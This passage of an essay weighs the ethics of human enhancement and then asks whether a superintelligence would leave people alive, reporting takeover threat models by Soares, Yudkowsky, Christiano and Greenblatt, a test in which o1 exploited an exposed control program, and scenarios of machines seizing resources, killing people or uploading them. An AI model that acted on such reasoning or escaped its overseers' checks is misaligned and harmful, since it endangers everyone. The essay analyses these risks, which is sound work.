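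The argument applies to edited embryos, but not to the sister, who chose her own treatments at 70. Even for embryos, Habermas claims only that "we cannot rule out" that knowing about the design would restrict a person's choices. Bostrom replies that a woman with selected genes has as much choice as a woman with random ones, and more if the selection made her healthier or better able to control herself. He adds that people in the 1970s wrongly predicted severe psychological harm to children conceived by in vitro fertilisation. The precedent is imperfect because those parents were not choosing their child's talents.

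Hans Jonas, another German philosopher, had described such choices as a bondage of the living to the dead. Bostrom thinks Jonas overlooked that later generations will have much better technology, which will let them become less intelligent or die sooner if they prefer. After superintelligence, this is a good reply about edits to memory or lifespan, but a weaker one about edits that shape what a person wants. A man whose parents gave him a passion for the violin may be able to remove it but never want to, because the passion affects how he judges whether to keep it. Habermas's worry is therefore a much stronger objection to designing a child for a particular life than to giving her capacities that are useful in almost any life.

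### Life as a gift

In *The Case Against Perfection* (2004), the American philosopher Michael Sandel objected to the wish for mastery. He argued that people's talents are not wholly their own doing, and that knowing this keeps successful people humble and willing to support the unlucky, as people buy insurance together because none of them knows who will fall ill. If parents could choose their children's traits, talents would come from design rather than luck, and talented people might feel they owed nothing to anyone. Parents would also be to blame for whatever they failed to choose. Sandel noted that some parents of children with Down's syndrome already feel that others blame them for not having had a prenatal test.

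Bostrom replies that a desire can express a bad attitude and still be for something good. An ungrateful man who recovers from pneumonia is as healthy as a grateful one. Bostrom is right about the value of the result, but he doesn't answer Sandel's point about insurance, which concerns how people will treat each other. The sister no longer gets the diseases of old age, so when her city votes on the budget for her brother's hospital, she can't reason that she may need a bed there next year.

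On the other hand, superintelligence weakens the link between enhancement and pride. The sister asked for her new body and machines provided it, so it is as much an unearned gift as any talent she was born with.

Leon Kass, an American physician and bioethicist, went further than Sandel. He wrote that turning a man into a cockroach would be dehumanising, and that turning him into more than a man might be too. Bostrom answers, much as Buchanan does, that human nature includes bad traits. He adds that nature also gives us cancer, malaria and dementia.

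Kass also predicted that technical mastery over human nature would inevitably turn people into contented cows, like the inhabitants of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bostrom points out that Huxley's characters are not posthuman. Their rulers deliberately stunted most of them, and their minds are worse than ours. So the novel is a warning about governments that control reproduction, and he thinks the best protection is to let individuals decide. That would address the stunting but not entirely the contentment. If people could set their own moods, a population could still drift into drugged satisfaction through individual choices, without a ruler imposing it.

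Bostrom later used the philosopher Aurel Kolnai's description of dignity as a quality people recognise when they meet it. A critic replied in The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* that several passages in Kolnai warn against the kind of posthuman world Bostrom goes on to imagine, and that Bostrom doesn't confront them.

### The Catholic statements of 2026

Sandel writes for believers and unbelievers alike, and he doesn't specify who gives the gift. The Catholic Church teaches that God does, and in 2026 it published two long statements on what follows from that belief. One is *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter from Pope Leo XIV on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. He signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the workers of the industrial age (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope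 Leo XIV*, 2026). In paragraphs 112 to 128, the Pope teaches that humanity often flourishes through its limits and that nothing must ever replace or surpass it, but he welcomes technology that relieves suffering.

The other is the International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, a study by a group of theologians who advise the Vatican. It treats transhumanism and posthumanism as different mistakes. It calls the transhumanist hope of immortality naive and arrogant, and describes posthumanism as escapism that starts from contempt for the human.

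The theologians think people's desire to be more than they are is part of human nature. They borrow Dante's word *transumanar*, roughly "to pass beyond the human", to describe its proper fulfilment, which is union with God. In their view, a person receives that union through grace and cannot bring it about. Bostrom had noticed the same resemblance, writing that many religious people already expect to become something like a posthuman after death and expect it to be very good for them. Both sides therefore agree that a radical transformation might benefit a person, but they disagree about who may carry it out and what it should lead to.

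The International Theological Commission offers several tests for a proposed change, and some of them don't depend on believing in God:

- Does the wish come from resentment of the human condition and the body, or from a struggle against unjust conditions?
- Does it make acceptance depend on becoming more perfect, so that some people come to seem superfluous?
- Would it divide humanity into a superior group and a "primitive" group doomed to extinction, and who would decide which people go where?
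- Does it draw money and attention away from people who are suffering now?

The theologians add that hospitals and schools exist because people share the same needs, and that transhumanists struggle to explain what would hold a society together once people's needs differ. This extends Sandel's point about insurance to institutions in general.

Parts of this are unfair as a description of what transhumanists want. Bostrom wants everyone to have access to the treatments, partly for the sake of solidarity and reducing inequality, and he thinks this is a reason to move faster. But it is harder to dismiss as a prediction, because wide access helps people who couldn't otherwise afford the treatments, but not people like the brother, who could have them and don't want them.

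The claim about limits is harder to assess. The theologians see dependence and vulnerability as part of every human life. They write that God does not directly will congenital disability, but that within a whole life it can be an occasion for goodness, wisdom and beauty. Many people who have lived with a disability or nursed a parent would agree, but it doesn't follow that any particular limit should stay. A man who has learned patience from ten years of arthritis can still be right to take the cure. Bostrom points out that posthumans could also be vulnerable, dependent and limited. The rejuvenated sister is all three, since she can still drown or lose a friend.

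Both documents also need to distinguish relieving suffering from escaping the human condition, which is hard to do for ageing. The International Theological Commission praises early diagnosis and prevention but criticises the dream of avoiding pain, ageing and death. Suppose doctors prevented heart disease, then cancer, dementia and eventually every other disease of old age. The Church could welcome each step as relief from suffering, yet by the end the patients would have stopped ageing in every way that matters to them. The theologians could answer that the difference lies in the motive, since a woman can want to see her grandchildren grow up without resenting that she is mortal. But they would then be objecting to one reason for taking the treatment and not to the treatment itself.

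### The posthumanist objection

Posthumanists would say that all these writers, including the Pope and Bostrom, are wrong to start by putting the human at the centre. Donna Haraway made an early version of this argument in *A Cyborg Manifesto* (1985), using the cyborg, part organism and part machine, as an image of people who have never been clearly separate from animals, tools and each other. Rosi Braidotti argued in *The Posthuman* (2013) that the "Man" of European humanism never represented everybody. This ideal was male, white, handsome and able-bodied, like Leonardo da Vinci's Vitruvian Man. Europeans used it to rank women and colonised peoples as less than fully human, and people still use the gap between humans and other animals to excuse how animals are treated in slaughterhouses. On this view, preserving human nature means preserving the ranking, and transhumanism makes it worse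 by giving the man at the top even more power.

The history is largely right, and it is a good reason to distrust anyone who offers a short list of what makes people truly human. But people harmed by the ranking have often fought it by appealing to a common humanity. The medallion that British abolitionists wore from 1787 showed a man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" The appeal worked because the category "human" was too narrow in practice and could be widened. Anyone who abandons the category has to find another way to protect weak people. This matters to the brother, who will be among the weakest persons in a world of enhanced minds.

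### Goods that need a human standpoint

Agar openly accepts human-centredness. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he argued that some things are valuable only from a human standpoint and are no worse for it. A runner who trains for a year and finishes a marathon in four hours has achieved something worthwhile. If her legs were enhanced so that she could finish in four minutes, her capacity would be sixty times greater by an objective measure, but finishing would no longer be the achievement she cared about. She may likewise lose what she values in bringing up a child if the child thinks ten thousand times more slowly than she does, or in a friendship if she can predict every sentence her friend says. Agar therefore favours moderate enhancement, which leaves people able to care about such things, and opposes radical enhancement, which does not.

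Bostrom replies that a listener who has learned to enjoy Schoenberg can still enjoy folk songs, and that posthumans could find harder challenges and create new culture. His musical example is convincing about appreciation but less so about achievement, because an adult who enjoys playing noughts and crosses with a five-year-old does not enjoy it as a contest.

The deeper disagreement is about whose standards should count. Bostrom uses David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it, were you fully acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. On this theory, posthuman goods may already be values for people who can't yet see why, just as a child can't see why adults care so much about romantic love. Agar reasonably replies that a person would have to become posthuman to be fully acquainted with posthuman life, so the approval would come from the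 changed person. A child who grows up is also changed, but he grows into a kind of life that the adults around him already share and can vouch for, while nobody can yet vouch for posthuman life.

A follower of Foot, who judges each creature by its own form of life, might object that becoming a rhododendron would not benefit a clover. Bostrom answers that people, unlike clovers, have interests that don't come from any function. A woman who needs sleep has a reason to sleep, but this doesn't give her a reason to keep needing it.

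Bostrom makes an exception for some personal commitments. He imagines a Mr Bloggs who is so devoted to his wife that he would never act against her deepest wishes, one of which is that he not become posthuman. Becoming posthuman might then be bad for him, even if he would live longer and understand more. Bostrom treats this as a special case, but it may be common if many people refuse enhancement, because most of those who accept will then have a parent, a child or a brother who refused. Such commitments give particular people a reason to refuse enhancement for themselves, but not a reason to stop others from accepting it.

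### Keeping what already exists

The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a kind of conservatism in an essay published posthumously in 2011. He argued that the right response to something valuable in itself is to cherish it, not merely to maximize the total value in the world. Suppose a town could demolish its medieval chapel and build a slightly more beautiful one on the site. Someone who cares only about the total amount of beauty should favor this. Cohen thought that something would still be lost, because the old chapel was valuable and would be gone. He allowed that a large enough gain could justify the loss. He also thought that some things should be accepted as given, and that a wish to master everything was repugnant.

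Applied to people, the argument gives a reason to preserve human nature even if something better is possible, which a list of typical human traits does not. It also explains why many people would dislike a future in which better beings had replaced humans, even if nobody suffered in the process.

Cohen's argument protects less than a defender of human nature might hope. He wanted to keep what is valuable, so the argument doesn't cover cancer, cruelty or failing eyesight. In 2013 Jonathan Pugh, Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu pointed out that it can also support enhancement. The sister is an existing valuable thing, and rejuvenation preserved her when ageing was destroying her. The argument is a stronger objection to an enhancement that replaces her character with a better one. If everybody changed, the human way of life, with its childhoods and successive generations, would end, and on Cohen's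 view that would also be a loss. But if enough people choose to live as the brother does, nobody has to forbid change to avoid that loss.

### The case for change

In a 2008 paper, Bostrom argues that some posthuman ways of living would be very good, and that it could be good for most people now alive to become posthuman. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because it may be good to be Joseph Haydn even if it would not be good for someone else to turn into him.

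Bostrom supports the first claim by appealing to the people best placed to judge. Gifted musicians seem at least as eager to improve their ear as people with a poor one, whereas a millionaire gets less out of another hundred dollars than a pauper does. If each gain in a capacity is worth having throughout the human range, it would be strange for further gains to become worthless exactly where that range happens to end. He admits that people with a good ear may have it because they always cared more about music, in which case their eagerness would reflect an old passion and not superior knowledge.

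He supports his view that the best ways of living may lie beyond human limits by comparing humanity to a tribe that has always lived in one deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and the sea stretching to the horizon. The sage tells the others that so much land must contain something of great value.

The tribe in this comparison has a good reason to send scouts but less reason to move, because a large unexplored country will have swamps as well as pastures. Scouts can also come home and describe what they found in words the others understand. Someone who has altered his mind may not want to change back, and others can't tell whether that is because his new state is wonderful or because the alteration removed his desire to return. Bostrom himself recommends exploring carefully and in small steps.

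### The reversal test

In 2006 Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for whether opponents of enhancement merely prefer what they are used to, which psychologists call status quo bias. People who think it would be bad to increase some quantity are asked whether it would also be bad to decrease it. If they say yes, they should explain why the present level is the best one, or close to it. If they can't, we have reason to suspect bias.

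Hardly anyone would want to cut a healthy life of 80 years to 40, so someone who also opposes extending it to 160 has to explain why the best length is near 80. Dictators who never die and a world with few children are serious objections to very long lives. But to justify a limit near 80, they would have to start outweighing the benefits of extra life at about that age, rather than at 60 or 120, and neither objection is specific to that age. Bostrom reports that many people, when asked how long they would like to live, give an age between 85 and 90. He trusts the judgment of the very old more, because a clear-headed woman of 90 knows better than she did at 20 whether another year is worth having. Similarly, many healthy people believe that life with paralysed legs would not be worth living, while most people who have paralysed legs find that it is.

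For intelligence, Bostrom and Ord added a second version of the test. Suppose a poison gets into the water supply and damages everyone's brain. No one can remove it, so scientists develop a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Years later, the poison starts to disappear on its own. If, for example, the poison had lowered the average IQ by 10 points and the therapy had raised it by 10, the average will now climb from 100 to 110. Anyone who thinks 110 would be bad should want to put more poison in the water. Almost nobody does, which suggests that people object less to a higher average than to doing something to reach it.

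Cohen's argument gives opponents one way to defend a preference for the status quo. In 2015 the philosopher Jacob Nebel argued that such a preference needn't be irrational if existing valuable things deserve some loyalty. But this defense only covers things that are valuable, and it is hard to see what is precious about an average IQ of 100.

A more serious difficulty is that the test examines one trait at a time, as if each could be changed without affecting the others. Some traits are already close to their best level because other parts of a person depend on that level.

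| Trait | Would less be bad? | Would more be bad? | Reason to think the present level is near the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy lifespan | Yes | Disputed | Weak: no known benefit depends on a limit near 80 |
| Intelligence | Yes | Disputed | Weak: bigger brains used more food and made birth more dangerous, but both matter less now |
| Body temperature | Yes | Yes | Strong: the body's chemistry works only within a narrow range |
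| Forgetting | Probably | Yes | Some: a few people remember almost every day of their lives, and some of them find it a burden |
| Jealousy | Disputed | Yes | Some, if jealousy and love come from the same attachment |

The last row comes from Fukuyama, who thinks good and bad human traits are so closely connected that nobody can safely remove the bad ones. He says people who never felt jealous would never feel love either. Bostrom concedes that it isn't obvious how much people should forget.

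The problem gets worse when several traits can change at once. If ten traits can each go up, go down or stay the same, there are 59,049 possible human natures, and the reversal test covers only the 20 that differ from ours in a single trait. Ten changes might each pass the test but be disastrous together, and two changes that are good only as a pair might each fail it. Bostrom says that a long life is worth more to someone who has the mind to find new interests and the temperament to enjoy them, so a society that tried long life alone could easily conclude that it was a mistake.

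Still, the balance among human traits isn't necessarily good, because evolution adjusted them to one another in whatever way left the most descendants. Bostrom remarks that if leaving descendants were the purpose of a man's life, he could probably fulfil it best today by donating as much sperm as possible to fertility clinics. The interdependence of these traits is a reason to change a few things at a time, watch for side effects over years, and keep changes reversible where possible. It is also a reason to begin with ageing, which evolution did little to prevent because few of our ancestors lived long enough to grow old.

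### Whether posthumans would count for more

Suppose the changes succeed and some people end up with minds far beyond the human range. Most people think a mouse has some moral status and a human has more, so perhaps people with such minds would have even more than humans do now.

Agar argued in 2013 that beings with a higher moral status than people are probably possible. A stone has no moral status, a mouse has some and a person has full status, and each step up comes with greater mental capacities. By induction, there may be a further step, to beings he calls post-persons. People can't identify the capacity that would give post-persons their higher status, but a mouse can't identify what gives people theirs either. Agar feared that post-persons might be morally permitted to sacrifice humans, even if they weren't wicked. Scientists infect monkeys with diseases to save human lives, and many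 decent people think this is permissible. If post-persons really had a higher status, they might be justified in treating humans the same way. Agar concluded that it would be wrong to create them, since deciding not to would harm nobody who already exists and wouldn't wrong post-persons who never exist.

Buchanan had taken the opposite view in 2009. He thinks a being reaches the threshold for full moral status when it can act on reasons and answer for what it does, and that having more of this ability does not raise its status further. On this view, a brilliant judge has the same moral status as her slow-witted clerk. John Rawls explained equality by comparing it to points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some are nearer the centre. To have a higher status than a person, a being would need a different kind of capacity, not just a better version of ours, and Buchanan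 finds it hard to imagine what that could be.

Both positions have problems. Buchanan has to explain why differences in mental capacity matter enormously between a mouse and a person but stop mattering once a being is a person. Agar's induction rests on very few steps, and people have often believed in ranks among persons that turned out to serve whoever was at the top. Buchanan's view fits what most people think about the persons they know, since hardly anyone believes that a hospital may experiment on less intelligent patients to save more intelligent ones. But Agar's mouse example shows that we can't infer much from our failure to imagine a higher capacity.

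Even if Agar is right, his objection wouldn't apply to most of what the sister's doctors offer. She would still be a person who gives and asks for reasons if she had a young body or a better memory. Only a new kind of mind could be a post-person, and an artificial mind would be as good a candidate as an altered human one.

Even if Buchanan is right, the brother could still do badly. Bostrom distinguishes a person's moral status from the value of a life to the person who lives it, and people with equal status can have very different amounts of life to lose. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug that the brother and sister both need to survive. At 85, he has about nine years left, while she has 1,400 on her old schedule of risk. A hospital that tried to save as many years of life as possible would save her over about 150 people like him, even if its doctors sincerely believed that everyone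 had equal status. To treat him as an equal in practice, they would have to draw lots or follow another rule that ignores how long each patient would live.

People can also lose rights without losing moral status. Buchanan took this danger more seriously than the danger of post-persons. A child has full moral status, but she is not allowed to vote, sign a contract or refuse an operation, because adults think these decisions are beyond her. If enhanced people came to run an economy that no unmodified person could follow, they might think such decisions were beyond the brother too, even if they believed he mattered as much as they did.

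## What it would take for a superintelligence to leave people alive and the Earth habitable

The brother can lose his vote only if he is alive. If machines do what people ask, somebody will presumably ask them to keep him alive. But a superintelligence with its own aims might have no interest in keeping him alive, and his body needs several things that a machine doesn't.

| | A person | A machine |
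|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Dies within hours in fully humid air at about 35°C, and often in less | Chips commonly run at 80°C, and space probes work far below freezing |
| Air | Needs about 21% oxygen at sea level, and passes out at around half that | Needs none, and oxygen corrodes its metal |
| Water | Drinks 2 to 3 litres a day, and eats food that took a few thousand litres to grow | Can use water for cooling, but has alternatives |
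| Food | About 2,000 kilocalories a day, or a steady 100 watts | Electricity |
| Land | About 0.2 hectares of crops, plus pasture | Any solid surface, or an orbit |

A machine that owned a power station would not breathe the air, so it would lack the reason human owners have always had to stop before the air became unbreathable.

### Why an indifferent machine might kill everyone

The argument that it would has four steps:

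1. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and matter, whether the goal is to prove theorems or to make paper clips.
2. People consist of matter, and they live on land, air and sunlight that a machine could use for something else.
3. A superintelligence could take all of this, and people could not stop it.
4. Unless its goals give it a reason to spare people, it will therefore take it.

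Amadori and colleagues quote Sam Altman, who thought a machine that hated people was a less probable danger than one that didn't care much about them either way and wiped them out while pursuing something else.

Far more energy is available away from Earth. According to *On Eating the Sun*, the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. But Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent machine could harvest the Sun and burn the forests too, as long as the forests yield more energy than it takes to collect them. All life on Earth stores only about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a twentieth of a millisecond, so burning it would help a machine only at the very start.

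Soares gives another reason a superintelligence might kill people, one that doesn't depend on energy. People who have built one superintelligence could build a second, which might rival the first. Killing people may be easier than watching them forever. One commenter replied that assigning several superintelligent guards to each person would take few resources compared with feeding that person. That is convincing if the superintelligence has already won control, but one still fighting for it may have no guards to spare.

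The first step of the argument fails for goals that a machine can fully satisfy with limited resources. A machine that wanted only to keep one house warm would soon have all the energy it could use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replies that companies won't stop at such machines. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that went off into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another.

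He also cites a test of OpenAI's model o1, which had to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. When the target computer failed to start, the model scanned the network, found a control program that the testers had left exposed, and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the text. The incident shows persistence at an assigned task, which is what customers pay for. It is weaker evidence that a machine would go on gathering energy once the task was done.

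### The price of sparing the Earth

Each square metre facing the Sun at Earth's distance receives about 1,361 watts. Earth's radius is 6,371 kilometres, so the planet intercepts

π × (6.371 × 10⁶ m)² × 1,361 W/m² ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W.

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Earth's share is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or less than one part in two billion.

Even if a superintelligence would lose very little by leaving Earth alone, it wouldn't necessarily want to. Yudkowsky is right about this narrow point, which he makes against some enthusiasts for rapid AI development, who infer that machines will leave Earth alone because they will hardly miss it. He compares this to expecting money from Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. If Arnault has $170 billion, then $77 is the same fraction of his wealth as the sunlight reaching Earth is of the Sun's output. He can easily afford to send a stranger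 $77, but he won't do it unless he wants to.

How much the machine gives up also depends on the design. Suppose it surrounds the Sun with a swarm of solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere, inside Earth's orbit. The gap that lets light through to Earth has to follow the planet round. If the collectors can't move out of the way, the machine must leave open a ring along the entire orbit, at least 1/23,000 of the sphere. The same share of Arnault's fortune would be about $7 million. Without any gap, infrared waste heat from the collectors might keep Earth from freezing, but crops can't grow by infrared.

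Keeping people alive without keeping the Earth would take even less energy. Eight billion bodies at 100 watts each use 800 billion watts, about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. Growing their food under lamps or in fields would multiply that by a hundred or more. A superintelligence that aimed to keep people alive could easily supply this much, even if it had only a small fraction of the Sun's output.

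People might hope to trade their work for sunlight, but gains from trade wouldn't guarantee their survival. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps them for Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. But the calculation assumes that Sylvania will go on existing, and leaves out whether Freedonia would gain more by taking its land. The possibility of gains from trade didn't save the horses that people sent to the glue factory when cars arrived.

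The brother's 0.2 hectares of crops receive about 400 kilowatts of sunlight on average. Solar panels on the same land would produce about 80 kilowatts, enough to run more than a hundred of the 2022 chips that, by Carlsmith's estimate, each match a brain in raw computing power. An indifferent machine would benefit from supporting him only if he were more useful to it than all of those chips.

### Whether a little kindness would be enough

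In a reply to Soares, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the training of chatbots on human feedback, agreed that sparing people would take few resources but drew a different conclusion. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, so even a very weak preference for or against people would decide whether it spared them. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people spend far more than that on protecting wildlife or honouring gods that most people don't believe in.

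Christiano thinks AIs are quite likely to have a weak preference for keeping people alive. Humans devote more than a millionth of their resources to powerless creatures, even though evolution didn't select for kindness toward them. AIs learn from human writing, and their developers reward them for behaving kindly. A mind with many messy preferences is also more likely to have a kind one. He still thinks an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, mainly because AIs may fight each other or threaten people to get their way.

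Soares doubts that humans are kind in the sense that matters. He might pay $5 to give every fish what it wants, but not if the same $5 could give the fish a future he thought was better for them. An AI might likewise prefer to use people's atoms for something else, such as an improved version of those people. Christiano answered that ordinary people would try something else if they saw that the fish hated their help. During the exchange, Soares moved slightly towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep people alive but warp them.

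In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects about half of the people now alive to die if misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, and he puts the chance of human extinction in that case at about 25%. Industrial growth accounts for 15 percentage points of that 25%, killing during the takeover for about 5, and AIs that actively want to kill people, or to remake them against their will, for about 4.

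Greenblatt's estimate for industrial growth starts from an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive won't be enough, leaving a 68% chance that the motive exists and is enough. The motive might fail because the AIs are impatient, or because they are racing one another and can't agree to slow down. They might also never get round to acting on it, since human organisations are bad at carrying out tiny priorities. Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, so the percentages deserve little weight, but the list of ways slight kindness can fail is useful.

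He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the machines' growth by less than a month. Any delay would permanently lose them some resources, because the expansion of space keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, but he estimates this loss at well under a billionth of everything the machines could ever use.

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of his fruit money on apples. An AI that slightly values people might likewise always prefer another galaxy full of whatever it values more. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an agent will give up a small share of what it has, however much that turns out to be. He thinks most people would not kill a planet of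 aliens to gain a galaxy.

Nobody disputes that sparing people would take only a small share of a superintelligence's resources. The disagreement is about what motives training will produce. Slight kindness might save people if the machines have something like scruples, but not if they care only about how much of the universe is arranged as they like. Present AIs often behave as if they had scruples, but they have never been able to gain a galaxy's worth of resources by abandoning them.

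### Kindness of the wrong sort

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a machine could care about people and still ruin them. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare such a machine to people who love nature but might, if they had the power, eliminate the parasites that eat animals alive. A machine that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise alter it.

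They imagine several other forms that a weak wish to give people what they want could take:

- The machine grants every wish, and somebody wishes for the end of humanity.
- It governs people for ever by the values of the 2020s, however much their descendants outgrow them.
- It counts all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematode worms, which are the most numerous.
- It decides that bodies use too much matter, scans everyone's brain and runs the copies on a small computer.

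The last of these is the most worrying for the brother, because it would save the machine resources. Redwood Research estimates that preserving the Earth might take up to a billionth of the machines' resources, and keeping people only as emulations perhaps a trillionth. A shelter on a ruined planet would fall somewhere in between. The less a machine cares, the more likely it is to choose the option that uses the least, which is emulation, and the brother has already refused that. Greenblatt counts it as killing to upload someone who wouldn't accept it on reflection.

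Listing bad outcomes doesn't show that they are likely, and Yudkowsky and Soares say theirs are not predictions. A machine able to run a planet could ask the brother what he wants and would understand his answer. The hard part is making it want to act on that answer, including when he says no.

### Trade with others, caution and precedent

A machine might also spare people without liking them, because it may one day meet aliens who would trade for living humans, or at least for a record of them. Greenblatt gives another possible reason, which is deals between parties that can never communicate, where each does what the other would want because it predicts that the other will do the same. One reader of his notes put the chance that the AI itself would care at about 1%, and the chance that the prospect of aliens would save people at 5 to 10%. Soares accepts that a sale to aliens is possible,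 but none of them suggests relying on it.

*Epistle to the Successor*, an appeal addressed to a future superintelligence, argues that a machine planning to turn whole planets into computers should avoid destroying anything it may later want, because it should expect to learn a great deal more. Rebuilding the living world could take more resources than leaving it alone, and the rebuilt humans would have less reason to trust the machine. This is a decent argument for keeping some people and some forests, but a weaker one for keeping eight billion people, since a curious machine might be satisfied with samples.

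A cautious AI may also be unsure whether it has really taken over. Christiano suggests that people who do control their AIs could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and reward those that behave kindly. An AI that can't rule out being in such a simulation might spare people as a precaution that would take few of its resources.

A machine that expects to meet something stronger might similarly want to set a precedent. It might follow the rule that Vinge remembered from Good, and treat its inferiors as it hopes its superiors will treat it. It has this motive only if it thinks the stronger party will care how it treated people. Soares rejects the related hope that an AI would repay its makers for creating it. The makers can't tell a grateful machine from a treacherous one before they switch it on, so they would switch on the treacherous one too, and it would keep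 everything for itself.

### Heat

Sparing people would take a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources once it could draw on the whole Sun. In its first years, however, it would have to build mostly on Earth, where people's land and climate are a large part of what is available. Christiano considers it much more plausible that fast-growing industry would wreck the climate than that a Dyson sphere would block Earth's sunlight. The climate damage could happen even if every machine had benevolent goals.

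Almost all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Energy use would have to reach 60 times its present level for waste heat to equal 1% of the sunlight absorbed.

To get rid of the extra heat, the planet has to radiate 1% more. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the temperature has to rise by about a quarter of 1%. Seen from space, Earth radiates like an object at 255 kelvins (−18°C), which gives

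255 × 0.01 / 4 ≈ 0.6 degrees.

Water vapour, melting ice and other feedbacks would raise this warming to nearly 2 degrees if they respond as they do to warming from carbon dioxide. If energy use grew by 10% a year, it would reach 60 times the present level in 43 years (ln 60 / ln 1.1).

| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of present energy use | Warming before feedbacks | Years at 10% growth | Years if use doubles annually |
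|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 0.6 degrees | 43 | 6 |
| 10% | 600 | 6 degrees | 67 | 9 |
| 100% | 6,000 | 48 degrees | 91 | 13 |

World energy use has recently grown by about 2% a year or less, so both growth rates are assumptions about factories that machines build and run. The oceans would delay the warming by some decades. But at 10% growth, energy use would go from a nuisance to a disaster in only 24 years, and would reach a level that makes the planet uninhabitable in another 24.

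Clean energy wouldn't solve the heat problem. Fusion reactors release heat just as coal plants do, and so does power beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because most of the light would have warmed the ground anyway, but they take up land. At an average of 40 watts per square metre, panels supplying 60 times present energy use would cover 30 million square kilometres. That is a fifth of all land and nearly twice the area now used for crops.

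Suppose a thousand AIs run the world's industry, and each wants the brother to live. Each AI gets all the output of its new factories, but those factories add only a thousandth of the warming. The AIs might all prefer a limit, but none would save him by stopping alone. An AI that obeyed people perfectly might not save him either, since people would ask it for cheap energy, as they have asked power companies for a century.

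### Limits, and who could enforce them

For people to go on living in the open air, somebody would have to hold industry to a few limits:

- a ceiling on the total heat that machines release on Earth;
- land and sea that industry may not take, enough to feed people and to sustain the ecosystems that farming depends on;
- limits on what factories put into the air and water, set by what human bodies tolerate;
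- a clear path for sunlight past anything that machines build in space.

These limits would restrict people very little. Energy use at a ceiling of ten times today's level would warm the planet by about 0.1 degrees before feedbacks. Shared among eight billion people, it would give each person 25 kilowatts, more than twice what the average American uses today. The ceiling would mostly keep machines from expanding much further on Earth, and they could still expand in space.

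Compliance with a limit on waste heat would be easier to check than an AI's goals. Satellites can measure the heat coming off a building, and nobody can hide a plant that releases a trillion watts. Getting everyone to comply is harder. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but few companies made them and substitutes were cheap. Governments have negotiated over carbon dioxide since the early 1990s, and emissions have risen by more than half. Like carbon dioxide, waste heat comes from almost every industry. Limiting it would become more like the ozone problem once building in orbit was nearly as cheap as building on the ground.

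Governments could enforce a ceiling while their officials control the power stations and launch sites. Once machines control them, only other machines could stop a factory from expanding. Those other machines would have to be strong enough to overpower the factory's owner and would have to want people to live, in a form that people would accept. That requires solving the alignment problem, at least for the machines that do the policing. Yudkowsky doesn't expect anyone to solve it in time, and favours a treaty that shuts down the development of superintelligence everywhere. Governments that go ahead anyway would need to agree on the ceiling and who polices it while people can still switch off the power stations.

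## Income, property and political power for people whose work is not needed

Suppose governments agree on such a ceiling in time, and the brother has clean air and a mild climate. He is 85 and lives on a pension. His granddaughter is 30 and, like him, has refused enhancement. She repairs boilers for a living, though machines now do it better. She needs an income, he needs his pension to continue, and both need a way to stop people or machines from taking what they have.

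### What her work would be worth

Comparative advantage, the principle behind the gains from trade, guarantees a worker some wage even if machines do everything better than she does. The number of machines is limited, so an hour of her work frees an hour of machine time for something else, and an employer will pay her at most what that time is worth. If a chip that matches her brain rents for $2 an hour, and we ignore the robot body it needs, she can't charge more than $2. If competition lowers the rent to the cost of the chip's electricity, about seven cents an hour, she will earn 56 cents for eight hours' work, which is below the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day. On Bostrom's higher estimate of the brain's computing power, replacing her takes 100 chips, so she could charge $7 an hour at the same rent.

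Pascual Restrepo's *We Won’t be Missed* (2025) models such an economy. He assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to turn computing power into any kind of useful work, and that computing power then grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and crafts. Growth eventually stalls if bottleneck work doesn't expand, but it can continue without any more supplementary work.

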